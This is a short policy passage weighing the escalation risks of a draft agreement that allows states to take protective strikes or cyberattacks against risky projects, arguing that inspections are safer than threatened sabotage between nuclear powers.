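The other main objection is the risk of escalation. Under the draft, members should not treat a measured protective action as provocation, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China viewing an airstrike on its own territory that way. Even a cyberattack could spread to hospitals or military systems, and the victim might not know whether it was the start of a larger attack. The strikes on Iran are weak evidence about this risk, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

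Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes it down, and that clear rules would make mistakes less likely. That is reasonable, but it supports agreeing on limits and communication more than it supports relying on the threat of sabotage. Covert sabotage might delay a reckless project in a small country. Between nuclear powers, inspections would be much safer, because inspectors could show that an alarm was false before anyone acted on it.
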